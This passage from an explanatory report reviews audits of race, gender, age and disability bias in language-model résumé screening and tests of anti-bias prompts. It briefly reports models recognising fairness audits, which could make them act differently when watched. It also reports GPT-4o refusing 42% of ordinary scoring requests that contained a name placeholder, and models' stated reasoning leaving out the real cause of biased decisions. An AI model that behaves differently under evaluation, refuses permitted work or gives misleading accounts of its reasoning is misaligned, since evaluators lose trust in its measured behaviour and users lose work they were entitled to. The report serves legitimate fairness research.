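Telling the models to base their estimate on the name alone made the gap larger in eight of the ten combinations. Racial differences were much less consistent. In the ordinary-recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. The racial differences are also hard to interpret, because when Keita and colleagues had four models identify the applicants' race, the models labeled the White versions as White only 8% of the time.

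Estimating a salary is a different task from choosing whom to interview. American women earn less than men on average, so a model may estimate a lower salary for a woman because it learned the pay gap from its training text, and it could still recommend her for the job. But if an employer uses the estimate to set an offer, she would be offered less whatever the reason.

### The newest models

The most recent audits mostly find no gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested three American models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). It put 40 names on each of 12 résumés and had the models rate each applicant from 1 to 5, decide whether to shortlist them, and rank them in groups of four. It did the same for loan applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender across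 the three settings was significant after adjustment.

The hiring results are fairly precise. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the Black-White gap was 0.2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. On the five-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, a very small difference in the same direction as in the 2024 audits. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the difference for those two fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

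Vohra and Ravikiran also checked that their method could detect bias, by adding artificial disparities to some of the emergency-patient rankings. Their method measured an added disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Disparities of 0.10 or less were too small to distinguish from zero.

A model could also appear fair because it recognizes an audit and behaves carefully. When Vohra and Ravikiran put four copies of one application in a prompt under names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When later asked the purpose of the request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore relied on disguised groups, in which the applicants' qualifications also differed. The models described only 2% of those as fairness tests, and none of the prompts with a single application. Recognition of the test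 therefore probably doesn't explain the null results, although a model's later description of a prompt is only indirect evidence.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on jobs in IT, law, medicine, hospital management and education, using 400 American first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-OSS-120B showed none. For the same orthopedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

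All of these audits used short, plain prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details about the company.

As of early December 2026, no résumé audit of the strongest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) has turned up in the research literature, though their developers may have run their own tests. The closest evidence is Vohra and Ravikiran's study of earlier models from the same three companies, but the differences between the two Llama models show that it is risky to assume related models behave alike.

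### A vendor's comparison on real applicants

Nearly all of these studies use invented or altered applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg and colleagues at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, instead uses about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. It tests general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, along with Eightfold's own Match Score, a product built to match candidates to jobs.

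Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957. The best result among the general-purpose models was 0.809, just above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. For groups defined by both race and gender, the lowest ratio was 0.906 for Match Score and 0.773 for the best general-purpose models, which put them below the threshold. Match Score also predicted more accurately, scoring 0.85 against their 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

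Eightfold profits if employers believe this result, and it chose both the data and the rival models' setup. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison, because the product and the applicants' records are private. Even if the low impact ratios are accurate, they may reflect differences in the groups' experience, or in the jobs they applied for, rather than an effect of race on the models' scores.

### Why the audits disagree

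The findings disagree partly because they come from different kinds of tool. In an embedding model, every word of the résumé, including the name, affects the similarity score. Wilson and Caliskan found that the length of the résumé and how common a name is in written text also affected who was selected. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can give the name no weight.

Four audits tested a model called GPT-3.5 and got different results, so differences in model generation can't be the only reason audits disagree.

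| Audit | What GPT-3.5 produced | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women higher | Minority applicants higher |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women higher | Black women higher than White women, Black men lower than White men |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | Men favored | White applicants favored |
| Keita and colleagues | Annual salary | Men higher | Mixed |

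The two studies may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times under one name. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. If OpenAI changed how the model responds to names between those dates, that would explain the difference in results. It would also mean that an employer's model could change without the employer doing anything.

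The type of answer a model is asked for probably matters too. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, so the gap there depends on the 9% it rejected. The hiring rates in An and colleagues' study depend on who scored 80 or more, roughly the top third. Both results could be right if a model favors men among weak applicants and women among strong ones. Nobody has tested this by giving one fixed version of a model the same applicants and collecting a yes or no, a score and a salary for each.

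The studies also differed in their applicants and in how they signaled race and gender. The applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' study were teachers. Most teachers are women, and Rozado's results suggest that this would increase a model's preference for women. Keita and colleagues changed descriptive wording along with the name. Their crossed experiment, which varied the two separately, shows that auditors can attribute a gap to gender when much of it comes from the wording.

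### Did developers overcorrect?

Several of the researchers suspect that the preference for women and Black applicants is a side effect of attempts to remove bias during post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The text a model first learned from may have led it to favor White men, and post-training may have overcorrected.

Gaebler and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for their results, and Gao and colleagues think it would explain why GPT-3.5-turbo differs from later models. VoxDev lists it as one of two possible causes; the other is that internet text over-represents certain social views. Rozado leaves the question open.

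The hypothesis has some support. Models from competing companies show the same preference for Black applicants, which is the reverse of the racial bias among human employers. The training text presumably reflects those employers' writing and decisions, so a model that merely copied them would be unlikely to prefer Black applicants.

A general push in favor of minority applicants explains other results less well. It should have helped Black men, but most of the models An and colleagues tested scored them lower than White men. Developers may have corrected for race and gender separately and neglected the combination, but this is a guess, as is the push itself. The higher salary estimates for men don't fit well either, unless post-training changed how models choose people but not what they had learned about the labor market.

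As further evidence, Gao and colleagues note that models favoring Black applicants also tend to favor women, as they would if one training method caused both preferences. But the correlation across the thirteen models with both results is weak, at about 0.31, and without GPT-3.5-turbo it falls to −0.07, practically zero. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women but no reliable preference on race, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest preference for Black applicants and a fairly small one for women. If post-training is responsible, it evidently did not affect every model in the same way.

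None of these studies compared a model before and after post-training, so none of them tests the hypothesis directly. Meta published Llama-3.1-8B both with and without post-training, so an auditor could test it by running the same pairs of applicants through both versions. The version without post-training doesn't reliably follow instructions, but the auditor could compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If that version favored White applicants and the post-trained version favored Black applicants by three points, post-training would be the cause, at least for this model.

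## How do models treat older applicants?

Researchers have tested age far less than race or gender, and their results conflict. In the most direct audit, all ten models preferred younger applicants, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Two other studies found a preference for older or more experienced applicants, but neither fully separated age from experience.

### Why age is hard to isolate

An auditor can change the race or gender that a name suggests without changing the applicant's qualifications, but age is harder to isolate because most American résumés reveal it only through graduation dates and career length, which also show experience. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review published by IZA World of Labor, notes that field researchers usually signal age through a birth date or work experience. Most audits of race and gender avoid this problem by keeping age constant,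 as Gao and colleagues did, so they can't detect age bias.

Suppose an auditor tests whether Northgate's model treats a 54-year-old payroll analyst differently from a 34-year-old one. Both finished their degrees at 22, the older applicant in 1994 and the younger in 2014. The younger applicant has worked in payroll ever since. The auditor has to decide what the older applicant did between 1994 and 2014, and most of the choices make the two résumés differ in more than age.

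| What the older résumé shows for 1994–2014 | What differs besides age |
|---|---|
| Payroll work | 32 years of experience instead of 12 |
| Nothing | A 20-year gap |
| Work in another field, such as retail | A change of career |
| Nothing, because both résumés cover only "the last ten years" | Nothing visible, though a reader may assume earlier experience |

The last version is the cleanest comparison because the two résumés differ only in graduation year. They have the same degree, college, employers, job titles, skills and recent experience, and neither has an apparent gap.

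Even this comparison is imperfect, because a 54-year-old with the same job title as a 34-year-old may seem to have progressed more slowly. Giving the older applicant a more senior title would bring back the difference in experience. Matching the two careers therefore tends to make older applicants look worse, while letting experience grow with age tends to make them look better. This could explain much of the conflict between studies.

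### Human employers

Neumark, Burn and Button (2015), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, faced the same difficulty in a field experiment with more than 40,000 job applications. They gave older applicants different work histories, including some with a late move to a less demanding job. They found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement age. The evidence for men was much weaker once they corrected for possible biases in the method.

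A meta-analysis of field experiments by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert concludes that employers discriminate against older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, and that age discrimination is worse in Europe than in the United States. Worldwide, older candidates were 34% less likely to receive a positive response, about the same as the racial gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment (33%) and far larger than the one Kline and colleagues found (8%).

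In a 2025 Australian survey cited in the University of Melbourne's *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, 18% of HR professionals said they were not open to hiring people aged 65 or over "at all".

### Higher scores for older applicants

The best-known study of age in ChatGPT's résumés is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*. In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. For most of the résumés, they supplied a man's or a woman's name, choosing names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested.

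The model made the women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation and gave them graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When it chose the names itself, the age difference was 1.3 years. US Census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so the model was not simply reproducing the ages of the real workforce.

The same model then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between age and score, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. After adjustment for occupation and name, scores rose by 0.04 points per year of age, or about 0.8 points over twenty years. Scores rose more with age for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

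These scores don't show that ChatGPT prefers older people, because it invented the careers as well as the ages, and a fictional applicant of 55 would normally have more experience than one of 25. Guilbeault and colleagues did not test the same career with two different ages. Their evidence about what ChatGPT assumes about women is stronger. A real applicant would supply her own dates, but a model might make the same assumption about a woman whose résumé omits them.

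*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, had the same problem. Most of the preference it found for candidates who looked more experienced came from how the test résumés were put together, not from age bias. A modest effect remained only under the casual prompt. An informal prompt may therefore lead a model to give more credit for apparent experience, which is not the same as age discrimination.

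### Changing only the graduation year

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came much closer to comparing applicants who differ only in age. They created short applicant profiles for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each profile gave a name, one job title, a degree, a college, a graduation year and a list of skills. The profiles had no work history, so older applicants had neither extra jobs nor a gap in employment.

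Each model received a job vacancy and two profiles and chose which applicant to interview. The researchers varied only the name and graduation year on one profile. The graduation year implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran every version twenty times, ten with the altered profile first and ten with it second, for a total of 121,600 answers per model.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the altered profile when its graduation year implied the older age range. The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, and employers would normally use the post-trained version. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

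| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −6 | −13 |
| Granite 4 | IBM | 0* | −10 |
| Olmo 3 | AllenAI | −5 | −9 |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | −2 | −6 |
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | 0* | −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | Nvidia | 0* | −5 |
| Ernie 4.5 | Baidu | 0* | −2 |
| Falcon H1 | TII | −4 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | −1* | −2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | −3 | −1 |

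The average gap after post-training is a little under six points. If the two age groups' selection rates are equally far from 50%, younger applicants are selected about 53% of the time and older ones about 47%, which makes older applicants about 11% less likely to be selected. This is well below the 34% average for human employers, although choosing between two profiles is a different task from deciding whether to call someone back. GLM 4's gap is much larger, and on the same assumption its impact ratio would be about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

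Part of the gap may reflect career progress instead of age. The job title stayed the same when the graduation year changed, so a "Chief Engineer" might have graduated three years ago or thirty. A model could favor the recent graduate for having risen unusually fast. The audit did not vary seniority and age separately, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from career progress.

The models also received brief profiles rather than full résumés. All ten were open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The results may not apply to the larger commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

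### The effect of post-training

Post-training increased the preference for younger applicants in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. AllenAI publishes intermediate versions of Olmo, so Bone and colleagues could look for the stage responsible. The gap grew from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and barely changed afterward. That stage also produced the largest improvement in matching applicants' skills and job titles to the vacancy. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the same training can make a screener both more accurate and more biased on age.

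The comparison also helps test whether developers overcorrected for race and gender. On average, post-training moved the models 1.5 points toward Black applicants and 1.1 points toward women. Nearly all of the race shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose penalties against Black applicants shrank from about 7 points to nearly zero, which looks more like a correction than an overcorrection. Nemotron Nano 3's gender results fit overcorrection better, since its preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

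A shared bias can do more harm than its average size suggests, because many employers may use similar models to screen the same applicant. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. After post-training, the models systemically excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Most of the exclusion came from the models agreeing about qualifications. That agreement can't explain the difference between the age groups, because their profiles had the same qualifications.

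### When the prompt states the age

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, such as loans, visas and parole, with stated ages from 20 to 100. The model was less likely to give a favorable answer for people over 60. A model may respond differently to a graduation date than to an age given outright.

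Only two of the 70 decisions were about job offers, and one of them shows why it is hard to change only the applicant's age. It describes a 30-year-old junior accountant with a few years' experience who would need extensive training. A 70-year-old with the same background would be much more unusual and might retire soon after the training ended.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, never picked a candidate when a hiring question asked them to choose by age. Claude refused outright 83% of the time and gave a noncommittal answer the rest of the time. In the same study, models did choose between candidates of different social classes. But a refusal to choose by stated age is weak evidence of how a model would use a graduation year on an ordinary résumé.

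Models' stated opinions may also be a poor guide to how they treat applicants. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine leaned toward older workers, most only slightly. Bone and colleagues found a preference for younger applicants when models had to choose one, but their study tested different models.

### An age limit in the software

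The preference in these audits came from the models, but an employer can also program one into its recruitment software. In May 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, three companies that hired US-based tutors to teach English online to students in China. The agency said the group had programmed its software to reject older applicants (EEOC, 2022).

According to Legal Dive, the software allegedly had an upper age limit of 55 for women and 60 for men. After it rejected one applicant, she reapplied with a different birth date and received an interview offer about a day after the rejection.

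The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup had agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the agency's claim that the company's software rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. The company denied all the allegations, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

News reports called this the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring, but the software may not have been AI in the usual sense, since Akin, another law firm, points out that it appears to have followed a programmed rule. The case is still relevant to language models because an employer can now write such a rule in plain English. If Northgate added "reject anyone who graduated before 1993" to its prompt, even a model with no age bias would discriminate by following the instruction.

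### Would an anti-bias instruction help?

There is almost no evidence on whether instructions change how a model treats older applicants. Bone and colleagues did not test any instructions. Tamkin and colleagues reported that prompts such as a statement that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences they had found in Claude 2, which included differences by age. However, Claude 2 is a 2023 model, the prompts gave the age as a number, and few of the decisions involved hiring. The casual-prompt result in *Minimal But Conditional* suggests that wording can matter, but it concerns apparent experience rather than age.

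An instruction about age is also harder to follow than one about race. A model can ignore a name and still judge whether someone is qualified. But Northgate's payroll job requires three years of experience, so its model has to use the dates on a résumé to count those years while disregarding what they reveal about age. Northgate's prompt prohibits inferring protected traits from dates, but it doesn't specify whether thirty years of payroll work should count for more than ten.

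## Does telling the model not to discriminate work?

Anti-bias instructions removed most of the measured bias in a 2023 test but barely changed the results of a detailed 2026 test on résumés. In the 2023 test, short statements about discrimination law brought one model's treatment of different groups close to equal. In the 2026 test, an instruction to ignore names and gender lowered five models' average preference for women only from 0.16 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale. The studies used different models, tasks and traits, so the wording of the instructions is only one possible reason their results differ.

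### Early success with Claude 2

Much of the early optimism about such instructions comes from Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Each of their 70 questions described a person in a paragraph and asked for a yes-or-no decision, where yes was better for that person. The researchers recorded the probability that Claude 2 gave to "yes", so they could detect a fall from, say, 60% to 55% that they would have missed by counting answers.

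From these probabilities they estimated a discrimination score. If *p* is the probability of "yes" for one group and *p*₀ is the probability for a 60-year-old white man, the score is essentially

score = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)],

averaged over the questions. Zero means equal treatment, and a positive score means the model favors the group. If the white man's chance is 50%, a score of 1 raises the other person's chance to 73%. The logarithms keep the measure usable when nearly everyone gets a yes and a favored group has little room to gain.

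With no anti-bias instruction, Claude 2 favored women, non-binary people and people of color, and disfavored people over 60. The differences by race were largest when the description stated the person's race. They were much smaller when only the name indicated race, and for Black names they were not statistically significant. Human raters identified the Black names correctly only 58% of the time, so some of those names were weak signals of race.

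The researchers then added different texts to the end of each question:

- **A plea.** It was "really important" to the user that demographic characteristics not influence the decision. Other versions repeated "really" two or four times.
- **A legal warning.** This repeated the plea, ruled out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups, and said that either would have legal consequences.
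- **A request to ignore the traits.** The full profile was there only because of a technical quirk, and using protected traits was illegal. The model should decide as if someone had removed them.
- **A request to think first.** The model should reason out loud about how to avoid bias and stereotyping before answering.

The legal warning and the request to ignore the traits reduced bias the most, leaving an average score of about 0.15 across seven traits. A score of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. This remaining difference of nearly four points is larger than any race gap Gao and colleagues found in fourteen models given no instruction, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Several other texts had smaller effects.

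Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude 2's decisions with and without each instruction to check that the instructions had not made it give everyone the same answer. For the two best instructions, the correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between stronger and weaker cases in much the same way. However, an instruction that made the model uniformly stricter with everyone could leave the correlation unchanged.

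### An equal-opportunity statement

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) found no significant race or gender bias even without an instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* credits them with a similar success for instructions, but there was no significant bias for an instruction to remove.

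They did find bias on other traits. They asked GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard whether 334 résumés suited jobs in IT, teaching or construction. Some versions included a sentence saying the applicant was pregnant, had taken two years of parental leave or volunteered for a political party. Claude accepted fewer pregnant women and fewer women who had taken leave, and it favored Democrats over Republicans.

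Veldanda and colleagues also tested Claude and Bard with an equal-opportunity-employer statement in the prompt. The table shows Claude's gaps in percentage points, first without the statement and then with it. It covers only résumés that belonged to the job category, so each gap is a difference in how often Claude wrongly rejected suitable applicants.

| Trait mentioned | IT | Teaching | Construction |
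|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 27.9 → 2.1 | 30.4 → 5.4 | 44.6 → 4.0 |
| Maternity leave | 5.8 → 3.3 | 6.4 → 2.0 | 15.2 → 14.3 |
| Political party | 47.1 → 48.3 | 38.7 → 39.7 | 33.9 → 34.4 |

The statement nearly eliminated the pregnancy gap but had no effect on the party gap. One plausible reason is that equal-opportunity statements usually mention sex, which covers pregnancy under US law, but not politics. If so, Claude applied the statement only to the traits it covered.

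The statement looks less effective when unsuitable résumés are included. In construction, the pregnancy gap fell from 33 points to 14, but the maternity-leave gap rose from 20 to 32. An employer that checked only for pregnancy bias would have concluded that the statement was working.

Moving the pregnancy sentence elsewhere in the résumé, without adding any statement, also reduced the gaps among suitable applicants, to 11 points in IT, 17 in teaching and 28 in construction. The statement reduced them more, but Claude's reaction evidently depended partly on where the pregnancy sentence appeared.

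### Written guidance on disability

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of a configured model with an unconfigured one, and it used a much longer configuration. The researchers used ChatGPT's custom GPT feature, which lets a user save standing instructions without writing code. They gave GPT-4 the role of an expert on "disability justice", mentioned that disabled people are underrepresented in the workforce, and asked it to advocate for inclusive hiring. They call this training, but it changed only the text that GPT-4 received.

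The test used one graduate student's real CV and one research job at a software company. The researchers made a second version of the CV by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student organization, all related to a disability. These additions made the second version stronger, so a sound screener would always rank it first. Each model compared the two versions ten times for each disability.

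| Disability mentioned | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| General "disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The overall improvement was statistically significant. Among the individual conditions, only the results for general disability and deafness improved by more than chance could easily explain, partly because each condition had only ten trials. The results for depression did not improve. Even with the guidance, the model ranked the weaker CV first in 23 of 60 trials.

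In its written reasons, GPT-4 described the applicant with autism-related awards as having less leadership experience, although that CV contained an extra leadership award. It also treated disability awards as a sign that the applicant's research was narrow. The configured model made such remarks less often, but it still suggested that an interest in disability justice might mean less experience elsewhere.

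The experiment can't show whether the guidance made GPT-4 neutral. The disability-related CV was also the better one, so the model could have improved its results either by judging fairly or by favoring any applicant with a disability. Glazko and colleagues checked that GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability. Comparing equally good awards with and without a connection to disability would have separated the two explanations.

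### One instruction, five newer models

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, by Hoffstedde and colleagues, is a much larger test on more recent models. It starts with 60 anonymized American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé was for two jobs, one senior and one junior, and appeared under twelve men's names and twelve women's names. The surname was always Sato, the most common in Japan. Five models scored every version under three conditions, for a total of 43,200 calls:

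60 résumés × 2 jobs × 24 names × 5 models × 3 conditions = 43,200.

In the first condition, the prompt included the applicant's name and no anti-bias instruction. The second condition added an instruction in Japanese to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. In the third, software removed the name before the model received the résumé.

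The table shows each model's preference for women as an effect size, which is the average difference between the woman's and the man's scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 | −25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 | still significant | |
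| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 | −22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 | −47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072* | 0.125 | +74% |
| All five | 0.219 | 0.178 | −19% |

In raw scores, women's average lead fell from 0.162 points to 0.137. With whole-number scores, a 0.137-point lead could mean that about one woman in seven scored a point higher than a man with the same résumé and the rest tied.

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction produced "no meaningful reduction in bias". Their main evidence is an interaction test, which compares the gap between women and men with and without the instruction. Women's lead was an estimated 0.023 points smaller with the instruction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.068 points smaller to 0.021 points larger. The *p*-value is 0.31, so chance could easily account for the change.

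The data show only that this instruction does not eliminate the bias, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Even at the favorable end of the interval, women would still lead by more than 0.09 points. But the test does not rule out a reduction of 0.068 points, about 42% of the original gap, which many employers would consider meaningful. The paper also states that the instruction failed to reduce the bias in any of the five models, yet the estimates for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all fell.

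Llama's preference for women increased with the instruction and was statistically significant only when the instruction was present, but the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap heavily, so the instruction may have had no effect. The headline comparison also uses 2,976 pairs, fewer than half of the 7,200 that the full design would produce in each condition. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one wording of the instruction.

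### Removing the name instead

In the third condition, software replaced each name with a placeholder, and the preference for women almost disappeared. Removing the names cut women's lead of 0.139 points by an estimated 0.135 points. Hoffstedde and colleagues take this as evidence that the models inferred gender from names.

This result was inevitable because the man's and the woman's résumés differed only in the name, so removing it made the two prompts identical. Any remaining difference in scores had to be noise. The models gave identical prompts different scores 17% of the time, even with randomness set to zero.

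GPT-4o refused 42% of requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers left the model out of the analysis. They attribute the refusals to its safety filter. If Northgate's model refused at the same rate, 21 of the 50 applicants who reached it would have no score, and they might not be a random sample. A different placeholder, such as an applicant number, might avoid the problem, but the researchers did not test one.

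### Comparing types of instruction

Mentioning the law seems to help in the early results, but the experiments don't test it separately from other changes to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning repeats their plea almost word for word, then adds a ban on discrimination in both directions and a threat of legal consequences. Either addition could explain why the warning worked better than the plea. Their request to ignore protected traits also mentions the law, so it doesn't show what a simple "ignore this" would have done.

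Explicitly banning discrimination in both directions may be important because Claude 2 mostly favored women and people of color, as many newer models do. A model could interpret "do not discriminate" as a request to protect disadvantaged groups, and still score them higher. Northgate's instruction says that protected traits must not affect the score, but not that this includes raising it. Adding that would be a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tests it separately.

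There is weaker evidence that asking the model to examine its own thinking reduces discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues single out prompts that say discrimination is illegal or tell the model to ignore demographic information as the most effective, rather than those that ask it to reason about bias first. One of the reasoning prompts also told Claude 2 that its biases tended to favor historically disadvantaged groups.

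Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-discrimination instructions on newer models: a brief reminder of the law, Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning, an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, and a detailed framework for fair hiring. In simple tests, the average racial gap across the four was under two percentage points for every open model. Every prompt contained one of these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would have been without one. The gaps grew when the researchers added details about the company, reaching 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

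Guidance that promotes inclusion, like that of Glazko and colleagues, is the riskiest type to copy. It helped because GPT-4 was penalizing disability. Similar guidance could widen the gap in a model that already scores women or Black applicants higher. An employer would have to know which way its model is biased before using it, and that can differ by trait.

Comparisons between types are also unreliable because small changes in wording can matter as much as the type. Claude 2's bias grew when Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in an emotional style and shrank when they used a formal bulleted list. Bias varied about as much between these styles as between their anti-bias texts. Keita and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Burema and colleagues as further evidence that wording affects hiring results, along with an experiment with hiring emails in which acceptance rates shifted across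 820 prompt templates. Hoffstedde and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Gao and Kreiss, who found that minor changes to a prompt could reverse the direction of gender bias.

Rewording made little difference in the audits by Gaebler and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues, but they were testing whether a bias persists, so the same may not hold for instructions meant to change it. A fair comparison of two types of instruction would test several phrasings of each on the same model and the same résumés. Tamkin and colleagues came closest to this by repeating the word "really" in an instruction.

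### Why an instruction might fail

One explanation is that the name has already influenced how the model represents the résumé. Language models of this kind convert each word into internal numbers that can depend only on that word and the words before it. In both the Claude 2 and the Japanese experiments, the anti-bias text came after the applicant's details, so the model had already processed the name and the career history together. It could take the instruction into account in its answer, but it could not reprocess the résumé without the name.

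Karvonen and Marks tested part of this explanation. They located the patterns in several open models' internal numbers that correspond to race and gender, then neutralized them as the models ran. Gaps that had persisted despite an anti-bias instruction usually fell below one percentage point, so the models must still have been using information about race and gender after being told not to.

None of these studies tested whether the position of the instruction matters. Northgate's anti-bias text comes before the résumé, so it might work better than one placed later. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, since the late instruction worked well for Claude 2.

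Another possibility is that the model can't detect its own bias. When it gives a résumé 7 out of 10, it has no record of the score it would have given under another name, so an instruction to correct for bias asks it to fix an error of unknown size and direction. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had changed the decision. None of the explanations mentioned either trait. The written reasoning therefore can't be relied on to reveal this bias, though the model may still have access to the cause.

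Models can mention a trait more openly when the résumé states it. GPT-4 discussed disability at length in its reasons for ranking CVs. Veldanda and colleagues also drew hidden reasons out of Alpaca, a small open model, by selecting words that become more likely when a sentence about pregnancy is added to the résumé. When asked why an applicant was unsuitable, the model sometimes produced "Because of her pregnancy".

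Whether a résumé states a trait or only implies it may explain some of the conflict between studies. When the résumé stated a pregnancy, Claude largely stopped penalizing it if the prompt contained an equal-opportunity statement. The Japanese résumés revealed gender only through a name, and the instruction had little effect. An instruction may work better against an explicit statement than against an association the model never puts into words. No experiment has tested this by giving one model the same instruction with résumés that state the trait and résumés that only imply it.

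An instruction may only hide the bias. Keita and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues in which fairness measures concealed bias without removing it. A model might learn to avoid biased statements but still make biased choices, so an employer can't tell whether an instruction works by checking whether the model's explanations sound fair.

The last explanation is that mentioning a trait draws attention to it. A model told not to infer gender from a name may give gender more weight as a result. Llama's increase in the Japanese study fits this explanation, but it may be due to chance, and the other models with reported figures showed decreases. The Claude 2 results also count against it as a general rule, because texts that named race and gender reduced the bias. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need a control instruction of the same length that asks for careful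 scoring without mentioning names or gender.

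## Does telling the model about the company and the team reduce bias?

The evidence on whether company context reduces bias is mostly discouraging, although an employer might hope that a clearer picture of the job would make a model rely less on the applicant's name. When researchers added a real company's culture page to the prompt, three commercial models went from treating Black and White applicants almost equally to advancing Black applicants about seven to nine percentage points more often than White applicants. Other audits that mentioned the employer or its culture found small gaps, so the effect is not universal. No published experiment appears to have compared models with and without a team-skills profile.

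### Why it might help

A job description leaves many questions open, such as whether a career break matters. Without guidance, a model has to rely on associations from its training, and some of those may involve names. Company policy can answer some of these questions in advance, for example by stating that "we do not count career breaks against applicants." In the 2023 test by Veldanda and colleagues, even a general equal-opportunity statement nearly eliminated Claude's penalty for pregnancy among suitable applicants.

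A profile of the team's skills further narrows what the model has to judge. A résumé usually shows whether an applicant has written database queries, for example, and if that determines the score, the applicant's name can have little effect on it.

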